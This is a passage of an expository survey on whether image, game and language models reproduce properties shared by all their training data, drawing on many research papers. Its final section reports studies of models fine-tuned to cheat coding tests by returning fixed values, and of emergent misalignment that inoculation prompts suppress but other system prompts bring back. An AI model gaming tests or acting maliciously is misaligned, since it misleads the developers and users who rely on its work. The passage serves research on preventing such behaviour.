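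### Invalid examples in the data

This kind of eventual validity doesn't require every training example to be valid. Mehrotra and colleagues let the opponent include invalid strings and leave out valid ones. They prove that a learner can still succeed for every countable list, even with infinitely many invalid examples, provided that the invalid share of the data shrinks to zero.

A constant share of invalid examples can make it impossible to guarantee valid outputs. Suppose there are twenty types of string, and the learner knows that exactly one type is invalid but not which. If up to 10% of the examples may be invalid, the opponent can show all twenty types equally often. Each type then makes up 5% of the data, so any of them could be the invalid one, and the learner can't be sure that any output is valid.

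Breadth is more fragile. For some lists, the learner can't cover any positive share of K if invalid examples keep appearing forever, even extremely rarely. Mehrotra and colleagues show that partial breadth is possible again if the opponent can't present hard examples much too early. They compare this restriction to curriculum learning, in which developers train a model on easier material first.

A model's own outputs can also end up in later training data. *GenLimitLib* (2026), a formal library of theorems about generation in the limit, covers a version in which the opponent may present the learner's earlier outputs as examples. It includes a list of three languages for which no deterministic learner can succeed if it must always generate from a language on the list.

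### Which properties can a learner safely extend?

Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model trained on a fixed amount of data must make errors, while Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a learner can eventually stop making them. These results are compatible because the learners have to meet different requirements. A calibrated model has to make new statements about as often as the source does, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner can restrict itself to a narrow set of strings and take as long as it needs.

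Their theorem doesn't cover arbitrary facts, because it applies only to countable lists. If there are infinitely many people and each could have any of 365 birthdays, there are too many possible sets of true birthdays to put in such a list. More data doesn't help the learner. Once someone's birthday appears in the data, there is nothing new and true to say about it, so any new statement must be about someone whose birthday hasn't appeared. Whichever date the learner picks for that person, the true birthday could be one of the other 364.

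Kleinberg and Mullainathan's idea of closure separates such cases from safer ones. The closure of a set of examples is the set of strings that belong to every candidate language containing those examples. Any new string in the closure is certain to be valid immediately, not just in the limit. For the progressions that contain 5 and 8, the closure includes 11, 14, 17 and so on. For birthdays, it contains only the examples.

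A learner that sees only correctly spelled texts can guarantee correct spelling in a very large set of new texts. If a text is valid whenever each of its words is correctly spelled, the learner can recombine the words it has seen in any order, and every result will be valid. The only restriction is that it can't use words it hasn't seen. This guarantee requires knowing in advance that the property depends on each word separately, which the examples alone can't establish.

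Many scientific claims fall in between, because the data makes them plausible but doesn't settle them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* adapts Kalai and Vempala's theory to such claims. If half the plausible candidates are true, a model should produce about one falsehood for every discovery. In experiments on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, models trained on data with more singletons made more correct discoveries. A high share of singletons, which forces errors about birthdays, can therefore also lead to discoveries where the subject has some structure.

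A classifier can easily learn to accept "Greetings" and reject "Greatings", so err_iiv is close to zero, and Kalai and colleagues' bound allows perfect spelling without guaranteeing it. Language models make few spelling mistakes in practice, but the theorem does not imply that they will.

A model can also fail to follow a rule that its training data is sufficient to teach. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. Language models receive words as multi-letter tokens, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

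## Which shared properties do models reproduce, and which do they lose?

Image models tend to reproduce a shared property if it shows in every part of an image and survives small errors. They often lose a property that depends on the whole image, such as an exact count. If the shared property is the absence of something, a model may add it anyway when the rest of the data makes it likely.

### Six dots in, four to nine out

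Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, built training sets of 100,000 to a million images that all shared one feature. In one set, every image contained exactly six dots, in random colours and positions. A model trained on this set produced images with four to nine dots. The counts centred on six but skewed slightly high.

When every training image had three objects, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs) both typically produced images with two to five. A GAN trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. A VAE learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild them, and it makes new images by decoding random codes.

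The models reproduced other features more accurately. When all the training images showed a disc of the same size, or in the same place, the generated discs stayed very close to that size or position. The share of the disc that was red varied more. After training on discs that were all 30% red, the outputs formed a bell curve around 30%. When the training discs were either 30% or 40% red, the most common output was 35%, which no training image had. When they were either 30% or 90% red, the outputs formed two separate groups.

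Models of this kind usually compute an image as a continuous function of random numbers, which makes some in-between values unavoidable. If one set of random numbers gives a disc that is 30% red and another gives 40%, gradually changing the first set into the second produces every share in between. Continuity doesn't explain why 35% became the most common value.

*Negative Data Augmentation* (Sinha, Ayush and colleagues, 2021) corrected dot-count errors in a GAN trained on six-dot images by also giving its discriminator images with four, five or seven dots, labelled as fake. A plot in the paper shows the generator producing only six-dot images, though the paper reports no exact violation rate. The method also worked for rendered scenes with two objects, using scenes with one or three objects as negative examples.

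They also prove that with unlimited data and network capacity, negative examples would not change the best generator, because a generator that matched the training distribution would never produce such images. Negative examples help in practice because real data and capacity are limited. As with the validity oracle that Hanneke and colleagues studied, invalid examples give information about the limits of validity that valid examples alone do not. However, the developer has to know about the property in advance and be able to make images that violate it.

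### Diffusion models on the same kind of test

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in most image generation. They start from random noise and remove it step by step. At each step, a neural network estimates which change would make the image more like the training data.

*Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests diffusion models on shapes, household objects and hands, with fixed rules about how many of each can appear. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) adds playing cards and chessboards, which software can check. It also compares a model that works directly on pixels with a latent diffusion model, which works on a compressed version of the image.

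| Training images | What they all share | Outputs that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 drawings of triangles, squares and pentagons | At least one shape, none repeated | 0.6% |
| 30,000 rendered scenes with mugs, apples and clocks | At least one object, none repeated | 5.0% |
| 5,050 photographs of hands | Five fingers | 10.8% |
| 94,000 grids of four playing cards | Every card correct | 22.4% (pixel), 17.6% (latent) |
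| 190,000 chessboards | A legal position | 71.0% (pixel), 11.7% (latent) |

The violation rates depend on the model as well as the property, as the two chess results show. The object and hand models were also first trained on celebrity faces, so only the data in their last stage of training all had the property. Bhosale and colleagues tested hands too, but give two different rates for their unmodified pixel model, 11% and 23%. The automatic checks on cards and chessboards are firmer evidence.

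Image quality was a poor guide to whether the finger count was right. The hand result in the table comes from a slow method with 1,000 denoising steps, and faster methods gave the wrong number of fingers in 13–16% of images. With one of the faster methods, going from 25 steps to 100 reduced the share of hands too malformed to count from 18.1% to 10.6%, but the share of clear images with the wrong number of fingers rose from 13.0% to 14.6%.

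Scale doesn't reliably help either. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) tested whether models could draw the number of objects given in a prompt. Larger models and more training data did not improve the count and sometimes made it worse. The starting noise, rather than the number in the prompt, determined how the model laid out the objects. Fu and colleagues had more success by changing the task. They trained a model to generate a simple outline mask along with each photograph of a hand, and wrong finger counts with the faster methods fell to 10–11%.

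Bhosale and colleagues trace many violations to smoothing. In their simplest test, the training data was numbers in three tight clusters. Between two clusters, the ideal direction of change switches abruptly from pointing toward one to pointing toward the other. The network learns a more gradual switch, so a few samples end up in the gap. Anything that made the network's estimate smoother, such as less training data, put more samples there. The process also rules nothing out completely, like softmax in a language model, because each step adds random noise that gives every possible image a positive probability density.

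In the pixel model, adding a training penalty for estimates that are too smooth cut the share of incorrect card images from 22.4% to 2.3%, but the share of illegal chessboards fell only from 71% to 56%. One possible reason is that a card can be checked by itself, while the legality of a chess position depends on pieces all over the board. For example, each side must have exactly one king.

With cards, they reduced violations further by using the checker during training. In each of six rounds, they generated 15,000 images, discarded the incorrect ones, added the rest to the training set and trained a new model from scratch. The violation rate fell from 8.0% to 1.1%. Every image in the original training set was already valid, so the improvement came from additional valid examples, which the checker had selected from the model's own output.

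### Why one hidden fingerprint survived and another vanished

In *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* (2020), Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues wanted to trace fake images back to the model that made them. They trained one neural network to hide 100 bits in an image and another to read them back. They hid the same 100 bits in every training image and then trained several GANs in the usual way, on pictures of faces, bedrooms, cats and other subjects.

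The decoder recovered the bits from newly generated images with an accuracy of at least 0.98 in every setting but one, where it was 0.93. Guessing would give 0.5. The researchers then hid the message with two conventional steganography programs, which alter the numbers that JPEG compression uses to describe an image. They recovered the bits from the outputs of a GAN trained on those images with an accuracy of only 0.51 and 0.53.

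Every training image carried a message in both cases, so that alone can't explain the difference. Yu and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they didn't test. A GAN's discriminator is a deep network, so it may detect the kind of pattern that another deep network embeds but miss the changes that the conventional programs make.

The two methods also differ in how much error they tolerate. The neural decoder still read at least 75% of the bits after moderate blurring or compression, and even after more than half of the picture was cropped away. A generated image therefore only has to contain a rough or partial version of the pattern. Conventional programs typically store a bit in whether a chosen number is odd or even, so the smallest change can flip it. They also alter different pixels in different images to spell out the same message. The images then share the result of a calculation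 rather than a visible pattern, and a model that only approximates its training images would probably lose it.

How well the neural fingerprint survived also depends on how many bits must match. If each bit independently has a 0.98 probability of being correct, only about 13% of images have all 100 bits correct. Yu and colleagues require just over 75 matching bits, which a random image would reach less than once in a million attempts. By that standard, they distinguished generated images from real ones without error in every setting they tested. A developer can make a property much easier to pass on by choosing one with this much redundancy.

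### Local and global properties

A diffusion model can fail to reproduce a parity rule, which can only be detected from the whole image. In *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on pictures of 16 brackets in which the numbers of left and right brackets were always even. The model soon learned to draw clear brackets, but half of its images broke the rule, the same share as if it had picked each bracket at random. Under this rule, any 15 of the brackets look completely random, and together they determine the sixteenth. A network that compares only a few brackets at a time therefore can't detect the rule.

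They also trained models on images of four handwritten digits in which the top two always had the same sum as the bottom two. Of the 10,000 possible combinations, 670 obey this rule, and the training set contained 470 of them. About 90% of the images from a diffusion model with a transformer followed the rule, compared with 20.6% from one with a U-Net, an older design, and 6.7% for random digits. But fewer than 0.5% of either model's images showed a valid combination missing from the training set, so the transformer had mostly memorised valid combinations instead of learning the rule.

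Both the U-Net and the transformer can process the whole image, so both had the information they needed. Lu and colleagues measured how strongly each network's changes to one digit depended on that digit's own area versus the rest of the image. In the U-Net, more than 75% of the dependence stayed within the digit's own area throughout training, but in the transformer this share fell at about the time its accuracy rose.

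In a simple two-layer network, early training provably makes each output depend almost entirely on the matching part of the input if any two symbols in the data are independent of each other. If each output ever came to depend only on that part, further training could never change this. A network may therefore fail to learn a rule it can represent, because training does not move it toward that rule.

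*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) analyses the extreme case of a model that computes each pixel from only the small patch around it. Each patch moves towards some patch from the training images, independently of distant patches, so the model can combine pieces of different images. Such a model would preserve a texture that fills every training image, because each patch contains it. It could not guarantee the same number of dots in every output, even if every training image had that number, because patches on opposite sides of the picture could each add a dot.

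Models do reproduce some relations between distant parts, at least roughly. In *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, Han, Han and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on four kinds of simple picture, each with a coarse rule and an exact one. In one kind, the coarse rule was that the sun and a pole's shadow were on opposite sides of the pole, and the exact rule was that a straight line ran from the sun through the top of the pole to the tip of the shadow. They generated 2,000 images of each kind and found only one violation of a coarse rule.

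The models followed the exact rules much less closely. The fit, measured by R², ranged from 0.57 to 0.85, where 1 would mean that the generated shapes followed the rule perfectly. The training images scored close to 1. The conclusion was the same with larger training sets, higher resolution and newer network designs.

However, before checking either kind of rule, Han and colleagues excluded the 25–42% of generated images in which their software couldn't find all the expected elements. Every training image contained those elements, so unless the software missed them, the excluded images lacked a simpler property that all the training data shared. The near-perfect result for coarse rules applies only to the remaining images.

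### When the shared property is an absence

When a combination never occurs in a training set, every example shares the property of lacking it. Whether a model reproduces that property depends partly on the other examples. Zhao and colleagues trained models on scenes with two objects, in which one pair of shapes appeared in only a quarter of the colour pairs. With four shape pairs and four colour pairs, the model only occasionally generated the restricted shapes in new colour pairs, but with nine of each, it generated them in all nine colour pairs about equally often.

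The other shapes appeared in every colour in both sets, which suggested that shape and colour vary freely. The larger set contained more examples of this pattern, and they outweighed the missing combinations. In a similar test with coloured discs, models reproduced the combinations almost exactly when the training set held 10 to 20, but produced many new ones when it held about 100. Neither doubling the data nor increasing the network from 3 million to 24 million parameters changed this.

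A developer who wants variety would welcome these new combinations, but they would be violations for a developer who needs combinations missing from the training data to stay out of the outputs. Zhao and colleagues point out that some restrictions are real, because certain words can follow only certain other words. The training examples look the same whether a combination is forbidden or just happens to be missing.

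Language models can also learn a construction that researchers have removed from their training text. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed sentences with phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which a singular article goes with a plural noun. Models trained on the remaining text still preferred such phrases to altered versions such as "a five beautiful days". Further experiments suggested that the models had generalised from related phrases such as "a few days". In *Filtered Corpus Training*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) removed many constructions, one at a time, and found that two types of language model still handled them surprisingly well.

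These studies compared the probabilities that models assigned to correct and incorrect sentences, but did not count how often the models used the missing construction in their own writing. A model could prefer the correct version and still almost never produce it. Even so, the results show that deleting every example of something leaves other evidence for it in the training data. To keep a model from learning such a phrase, a developer might also have to remove "a few days" and other common expressions that resemble it.

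Training models only on old text repeats this experiment on a larger scale, but with a less reliable filter. Levine and colleagues' model talkie, trained on pre-1931 text, probably learned about New Deal laws from later documents that the filter missed, because no model could infer the names of future laws from older text.

Filtering out mentions can therefore work for arbitrary facts, such as names and dates, if the filter catches every mention. It is less reliable for anything that follows a pattern, because the model may reconstruct it from the remaining text.

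## Does the property hold in situations the training data did not cover?

Models often follow a rule in unfamiliar situations, but less reliably than on inputs that resemble their training data. Researchers have studied this in unusual detail in transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Every turn in the training routes was legal, and one of the models contains an accurate internal map of the streets, but that model still makes illegal turns when a ride becomes long and roundabout.

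### Legal turns and an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consisted of an origin, a destination, a list of directions such as N or SW, and an end marker. They built three training sets, one of shortest paths, one of near-shortest paths that allowed for varying traffic, and one of random walks. They trained transformers from scratch on each set to predict the next token.

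On test routes, each model's top choice for the next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. When the models planned whole routes between new pairs of points, 96–99% of the routes were valid. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from routes that the random-walk model generated for 6,400 pairs, the map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Random errors didn't explain these flaws, because a map reconstructed from correct routes corrupted at the model's own error rate was much closer to the real one.

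The models also failed when forced to take detours. As a model generated a route, the researchers sometimes replaced its chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a legal way to reach the destination. When each turn had a 75% chance of being replaced, the random-walk model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 51%. The other two models' shares fell to about 65% at a 1% chance and to zero at a 50% chance.

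### Why single turns are a weak test

In the tall Connect-4 game described earlier, a model that picks columns at random almost always makes a legal move without having learned any rule. This is possible because two boards with different numbers of disks can allow the same next moves. The difference matters only once further moves have filled a column on one of them.

Many intersections in Manhattan also allow the same turns, so a model can confuse two of them and still output a legal turn. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. Their compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. It samples the model's continuations of the first route and checks whether the model gives every step in them a probability above 1% after the second route. The random-walk model scored 0.50 out of 1, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05.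 Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true street map.

### The map inside the random-walk model

Outputs alone can't show whether a model has an inaccurate map or has an accurate one but loses track of its position. To find out, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activations of the same random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a direction in activation space. By checking which intersection's direction best matched the current activations, they identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections.

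Information that can be read from a model may not affect its output, so the researchers also edited the activations. They subtracted the direction for the taxi's actual intersection and added the direction for another next to the destination. The model then chose the turn that led from the new intersection to the destination in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 0% without the edit.

The model also represents how the intersections connect. For 99.4% of intersections, the researchers could recover every legal turn from that intersection's direction alone. Linear classifiers trained on the model's activations correctly predicted which intersection a turn would lead to 89.2% of the time, even at intersections left out of their training.

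Keeping to the streets and reaching the destination depend on different parts of the model. A signal that Beckmann and colleagues call the goal compass represents the direction of the destination and makes turns towards it more likely. When they removed this signal, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the share of rides that reached distant destinations fell from 94% to 23%.

### How the model loses its place

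The model represents about 4,500 intersections using activations with 1,600 dimensions, and 90% of the variation between intersections lies in 244 of those. The directions that represent the intersections therefore have to overlap, which is called superposition. On average, the angle between an intersection's direction and the nearest other one is 48 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for directions that don't overlap. As a result, activity for one intersection also partly activates others. This does little harm while the signal for the true position is strong, but if that signal weakens and noise increases, the signal for a wrong intersection can become the strongest.

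The model computes its position partly from its record of recent positions. When the researchers erased that record on rides of 27 to 34 moves, their accuracy in reading the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Restoring only the last six positions raised it to 91.7%.

Beckmann and colleagues call the route sampling behind the 2024 map reconstruction a "stress test". Its origins and destinations are typically 32 moves apart, compared with nine in the training data. The model made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides. The position signal became much weaker when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such states made up 0.1% of a sample resembling the training data and 5.4% of the stress test, but accounted for 57.4% of the illegal moves. The training routes contained only legal turns but gave the model almost no practice in this situation.

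Most slips are harmless because the model tends to give similar directions to intersections with the same legal turns, so a small error usually activates an intersection where the same turns are allowed. The recent positions can then correct the error. In a sample of stress-test rides, a wrong intersection had the strongest signal at 1.5% of steps, and the correct one was strongest again within five moves in 68% of those cases. As the correct intersection's signal weakens further, the wrong one is less similar to it and shares fewer of its legal turns, so an illegal turn becomes more likely.

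About 6% of the illegal moves were due to chance. In these cases, the model gave all illegal moves together a probability below 0.1%, but random sampling picked one. Softmax leaves this small risk at every step.

In the detour test, the model made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides. A single forced turn disturbed the position signal no more than a turn the model chose itself. But the lowest-ranked legal turn almost always leads away from the destination, so repeated detours produce long rides that remain far from it. The position signal weakens on those rides, as it does in the stress test.

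As a final check, the researchers strengthened the position signal by adding the direction for the taxi's true intersection to the activations after every move. The share of stress-test rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, and the share of detour rides that reached their destination rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This is strong evidence that the weak signal causes many of the failures. The edits are not a practical repair, because the program making them had to follow the taxi on the real map to know which direction to add.

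### What remains of the 2024 conclusion

For the random-walk model, Vafa and colleagues' reconstruction poorly reflected the model's internal map. The compression test was similarly misleading. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes and found that the model represented the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures arose later, during long continuations. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination from at most four moves away to more than 60, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

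The model does still make illegal turns and get lost after detours. The 2024 conclusion also largely holds for the models trained on shortest or near-shortest paths, because Beckmann and colleagues found only poor internal maps in them. The table gives the share of intersections they could identify with at least 90% accuracy, along with each model's results on the two tests.

| Training routes and model | Intersections identified | Stress rides with no illegal move | Detour rides that reached the goal |
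|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Near-shortest paths | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large model | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small model | 99.7% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small model, extra training objective | 99.9% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

The kind of training route seems to matter most in these differences. Random walks include wrong turns and loops, so they probably teach a model more about what to do away from the best route. Legality can't explain the differences, because all the training routes were legal. The amount of training doesn't explain them either, since the near-shortest-path model processed about 8.4 billion tokens, counting repeats, compared with 4.7 billion for the large random-walk model.

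The two small models have maps about as good as the large model's, but they lose track of their position less often. Part of this advantage may come from training on the data six times, while the large model trained on it once.

A model can therefore represent a rule and still break it. Even when all the training data follows the rule, the model may not learn to represent it accurately, or may represent it accurately but misapply it to unfamiliar inputs. Training corrects errors only in the situations that the data contains.

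### Training on more than the next token

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) introduced the extra objective in the last row of the table in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. Their method also trains the model to predict its next internal state from its current state and the next token. They prove that if a model met both objectives perfectly, its internal state would contain everything from the past that it needs to predict the future. Next-token prediction alone doesn't ensure this, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens instead of keeping a complete summary. In the taxi tests, the extra objective improved on the otherwise similar small model by at most about one percentage point.

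Another option is multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several future tokens at once. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the shortest-path taxi data. The best version, which predicted eight tokens ahead and had additional training losses, raised the share of valid routes from 99.3% to 99.8%. With a 1% chance of a random detour at each turn, the share rose from 69.2% to 73.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.108 to 0.143. These gains are modest, and the model still failed on more than a quarter of routes with rare detours.

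Without the additional losses, multi-token prediction can make violations more likely. Suppose the training data contains only two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. A model trained to predict two steps ahead learns that C and D both lead to E. Zhong and colleagues showed that, in a minimal linear model, this also strengthens the step from A to D, which never occurs in the data.

The same effect appeared in transformers trained on routes through random graphs. Predicting four tokens ahead instead of one lowered the total probability of legal moves from 99.5% to 98.5%, so the risk of an illegal move at each step tripled. Adding losses that tie the predictions to the model's internal states along the actual route raised the figure to 99.0%. A change meant to give a model a more coherent picture of its environment can therefore make it more likely to break a rule that every training example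 obeys.

### Chess positions outside the training data

Results from chess are more encouraging. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a model to choose moves from a description of the current board. They excluded from the training data all positions that only pawn promotion can produce, such as those with three white queens. The model chose a legal move in all 2,000 familiar test positions and in 97.2% of positions with more pieces of one type than a game starts with. On artificial boards with two to four white rooks and up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal.

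The model also played full games of Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions, and 99.36% of its moves were legal. If errors were independent, about 23% of games in which it made 40 moves would contain at least one illegal move. In a set of 1,000 puzzles with unfamiliar combinations of pieces, it made only four illegal moves. All four moved a pinned piece, which is illegal when it exposes the king to attack. The same puzzles contained hundreds of other pinned pieces that caused no error, so the model had learned the rule but did not apply it every time.

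This model receives the whole board before each move, so it doesn't have to infer where the pieces are. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models that receive only the list of moves so far, as the taxi models receive only the turns. All the training games were legal. On ordinary test games, the models with the largest training sets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time.

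Each model then played against opponents that made only legal moves. The strongest opponent looked one move ahead and picked the move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Against a model trained on 10 million random games, it provoked an illegal move in 44.5% of games, although that model had scored 99.86% on ordinary test games. In another 50.2%, the model wrongly declared the game over. Opponents provoked violations from all 24 models.

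A model trained on 16 million human games failed far more often when the researchers started it from unfamiliar positions, although it had seemed much more reliable before that. Against an opponent that moved at random, it failed in 10.7% of games that began with openings from its training data and 49.5% of games that began with 60 random moves. These failures include ending the game too early, which doesn't clearly violate the property because many of the human games in its training data ended when a player resigned.

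Balogh and Jelasity also trained classifiers to read the board from the models' activations. One opponent chose its moves to make this reading inaccurate. Even against that opponent, about 86% of the illegal moves made by the model trained on 10 million random games were also illegal on the board read from its activations. Unlike the taxi map, this board information seemed to have little influence on the model's moves. Training the models to represent the board more accurately made the reading almost perfect, but barely reduced the number of illegal moves.

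## Do models adopt a trait because every fine-tuning example shares it?

Models usually adopt a trait that every fine-tuning example shares, but this isn't guaranteed. Researchers have stopped a model from adopting such a trait by adding one sentence to the training prompts, without changing the replies. They have also removed a trait from the examples and still found it in the model's answers. The outcome depends on what the model could do before fine-tuning and on what else in the data could account for the trait.

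### Two shared traits, one of them learned

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) took a dataset of school mathematics questions, rewrote every answer in Spanish and in capital letters, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on it. The model learned both traits and kept them when it answered general questions from another dataset.

They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" placed before each conversation as a system prompt. When tested without the instruction, the model almost never answered in Spanish, but it still often wrote in capitals. When the training instruction was "You always capitalize your responses" instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. Tan and colleagues call this technique inoculation prompting.

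The replies were identical in all three runs, and every one was in Spanish and in capitals. The instruction changed which rules fit the data. In the second run, "always answer in Spanish" and "answer in Spanish when told to" both fit every example. These rules lead to different replies only when the prompt lacks the instruction, and the training data had no such prompts. The training loss therefore can't favour either rule, just as it couldn't determine how Reizinger and colleagues' transformer should continue strings that broke the training pattern.

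Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, tested the method by fine-tuning Qwen 2 7B on programming answers that all cheated by returning a fixed value to pass the one visible test. With ordinary prompts, the model learned to cheat. When the training prompts asked for code that passes only that test, the model later cheated less and solved more problems than with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions they tried, it solved more problems than before fine-tuning. Unrelated instructions, such as to avoid C#, worked much worse.

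They also trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Every training review that mentioned ambiance was rated 3 or 4, and every other review was rated lower. On test reviews with the opposite pattern, a model that relied on ambiance did badly. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambiance prevented most of the loss of accuracy, at least with the best wording of the instruction.

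### How an instruction explains a trait away

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising to the model. Training changes a model most where its loss is high. Suppose a model would begin an answer in Spanish with a probability of 1% without the instruction and 99% with it. The loss on a Spanish opening is then 4.6 nats without the instruction and 0.01 with it. Training with the instruction therefore barely changes the model's tendency to answer in Spanish, but the capital letters are as surprising as before, so the model learns to use them.

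Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, put the same idea into a formula for training on preferences. The ideal result of such training is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · ∏ᵢ cᵢ(x, y)^(1/β)

Here π₀ is the model before training, cᵢ scores how strongly reply y to prompt x shows the i-th trait the data rewards, and the constant β controls how far the model may move from π₀. If an instruction already makes π₀ favour a trait by as much as its factor would, the weights don't need to change to add that factor. The formula assumes that the traits contribute independently, and real traits may not. When Tan and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against Spanish, the model also learned less well to write in capitals, although a smaller Qwen model did not have this problem.

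The wording of the instruction matters, as this explanation would predict. After Tan and colleagues taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well against Spanish as the plain instruction. The effect was weaker in a similar test with Alice, who writes in capitals. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally gave more protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases.

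The fifth case fits less well because the instructions reduced cheating after training even though none of them made the original Qwen 2 model cheat. Small changes in wording can also matter for no obvious reason. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

Inoculation can even block a trait that no training example shows directly. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general, for example by giving dangerous advice. Tan and colleagues produced this effect with three datasets, one of which contained only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the general misbehaviour in all three settings.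 The models still showed the narrow habit that the training examples shared when prompted without the instruction.

### The trait can come back

An inoculated model may still show the trait when a prompt resembles its training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested it with other system prompts. Harmless prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", brought back misaligned answers. The same prompts did not produce misaligned answers from the original model or from one trained on secure code.

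Even a prompt with the opposite meaning can bring a trait back. In another test, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven made the claim in at most 1% of answers. With it, the rate was nearly 100%. Models also made the claim at substantial rates when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

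Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, asked why some prompts re-elicit a trait after inoculation prompting and others don't. Their inoculated Qwen 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction. That instruction is an explicit request for malice, but less direct prompts, such as one about unusual tips, also raised the rate.

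The best predictor of how much misalignment a prompt brought back was how similar the model's internal state just before it replied was to its average state in training. The rank correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity in wording. For capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a developer can't find the dangerous prompts just by looking for ones that read like the training instruction.

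A few examples without the trait can help limit where it appears. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues used training sets in which 95% of examples had both a wanted and an unwanted trait and 5% had only the wanted one. They gave the clean examples a variety of ordinary prompts, repeated them until they made up a quarter of training, and kept the inoculation instruction on the rest. Compared with standard inoculation across six pairs of traits, the models showed the unwanted trait less often under prompts that didn't ask for it, and kept more of the wanted trait on average.

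Repeating the clean examples did not account for the whole gain. Standard inoculation with the same repetition did worse because the repeated examples still carried the instruction, so they never showed the model how to behave without it. The clean subset also has to exclude the unwanted trait, which appeared more often when the researchers replaced some of the subset's replies with ones that showed both traits.

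### Blocking a concept during training

Developers can also leave the examples and prompts alone and change what the model can use while it learns. This is the idea behind Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) describe in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. It has three steps:

1. Find directions in the model's activations that may represent concepts. One way is to compare activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning and extract the main directions of change. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features.
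2. Read the texts that activate each direction most strongly, and pick out the directions that represent unwanted concepts, such as violence or crime.
3. Fine-tune the original model while removing those directions. For a single direction v of length 1, this replaces each activation h with h − (h·v)v. The finished model then runs normally, with nothing removed.

When fine-tuning used insecure code, CAFT reduced misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and by a factor of 6 in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both models could still write insecure code. Training on fewer examples did not have the same effect, so CAFT did more than slow learning.

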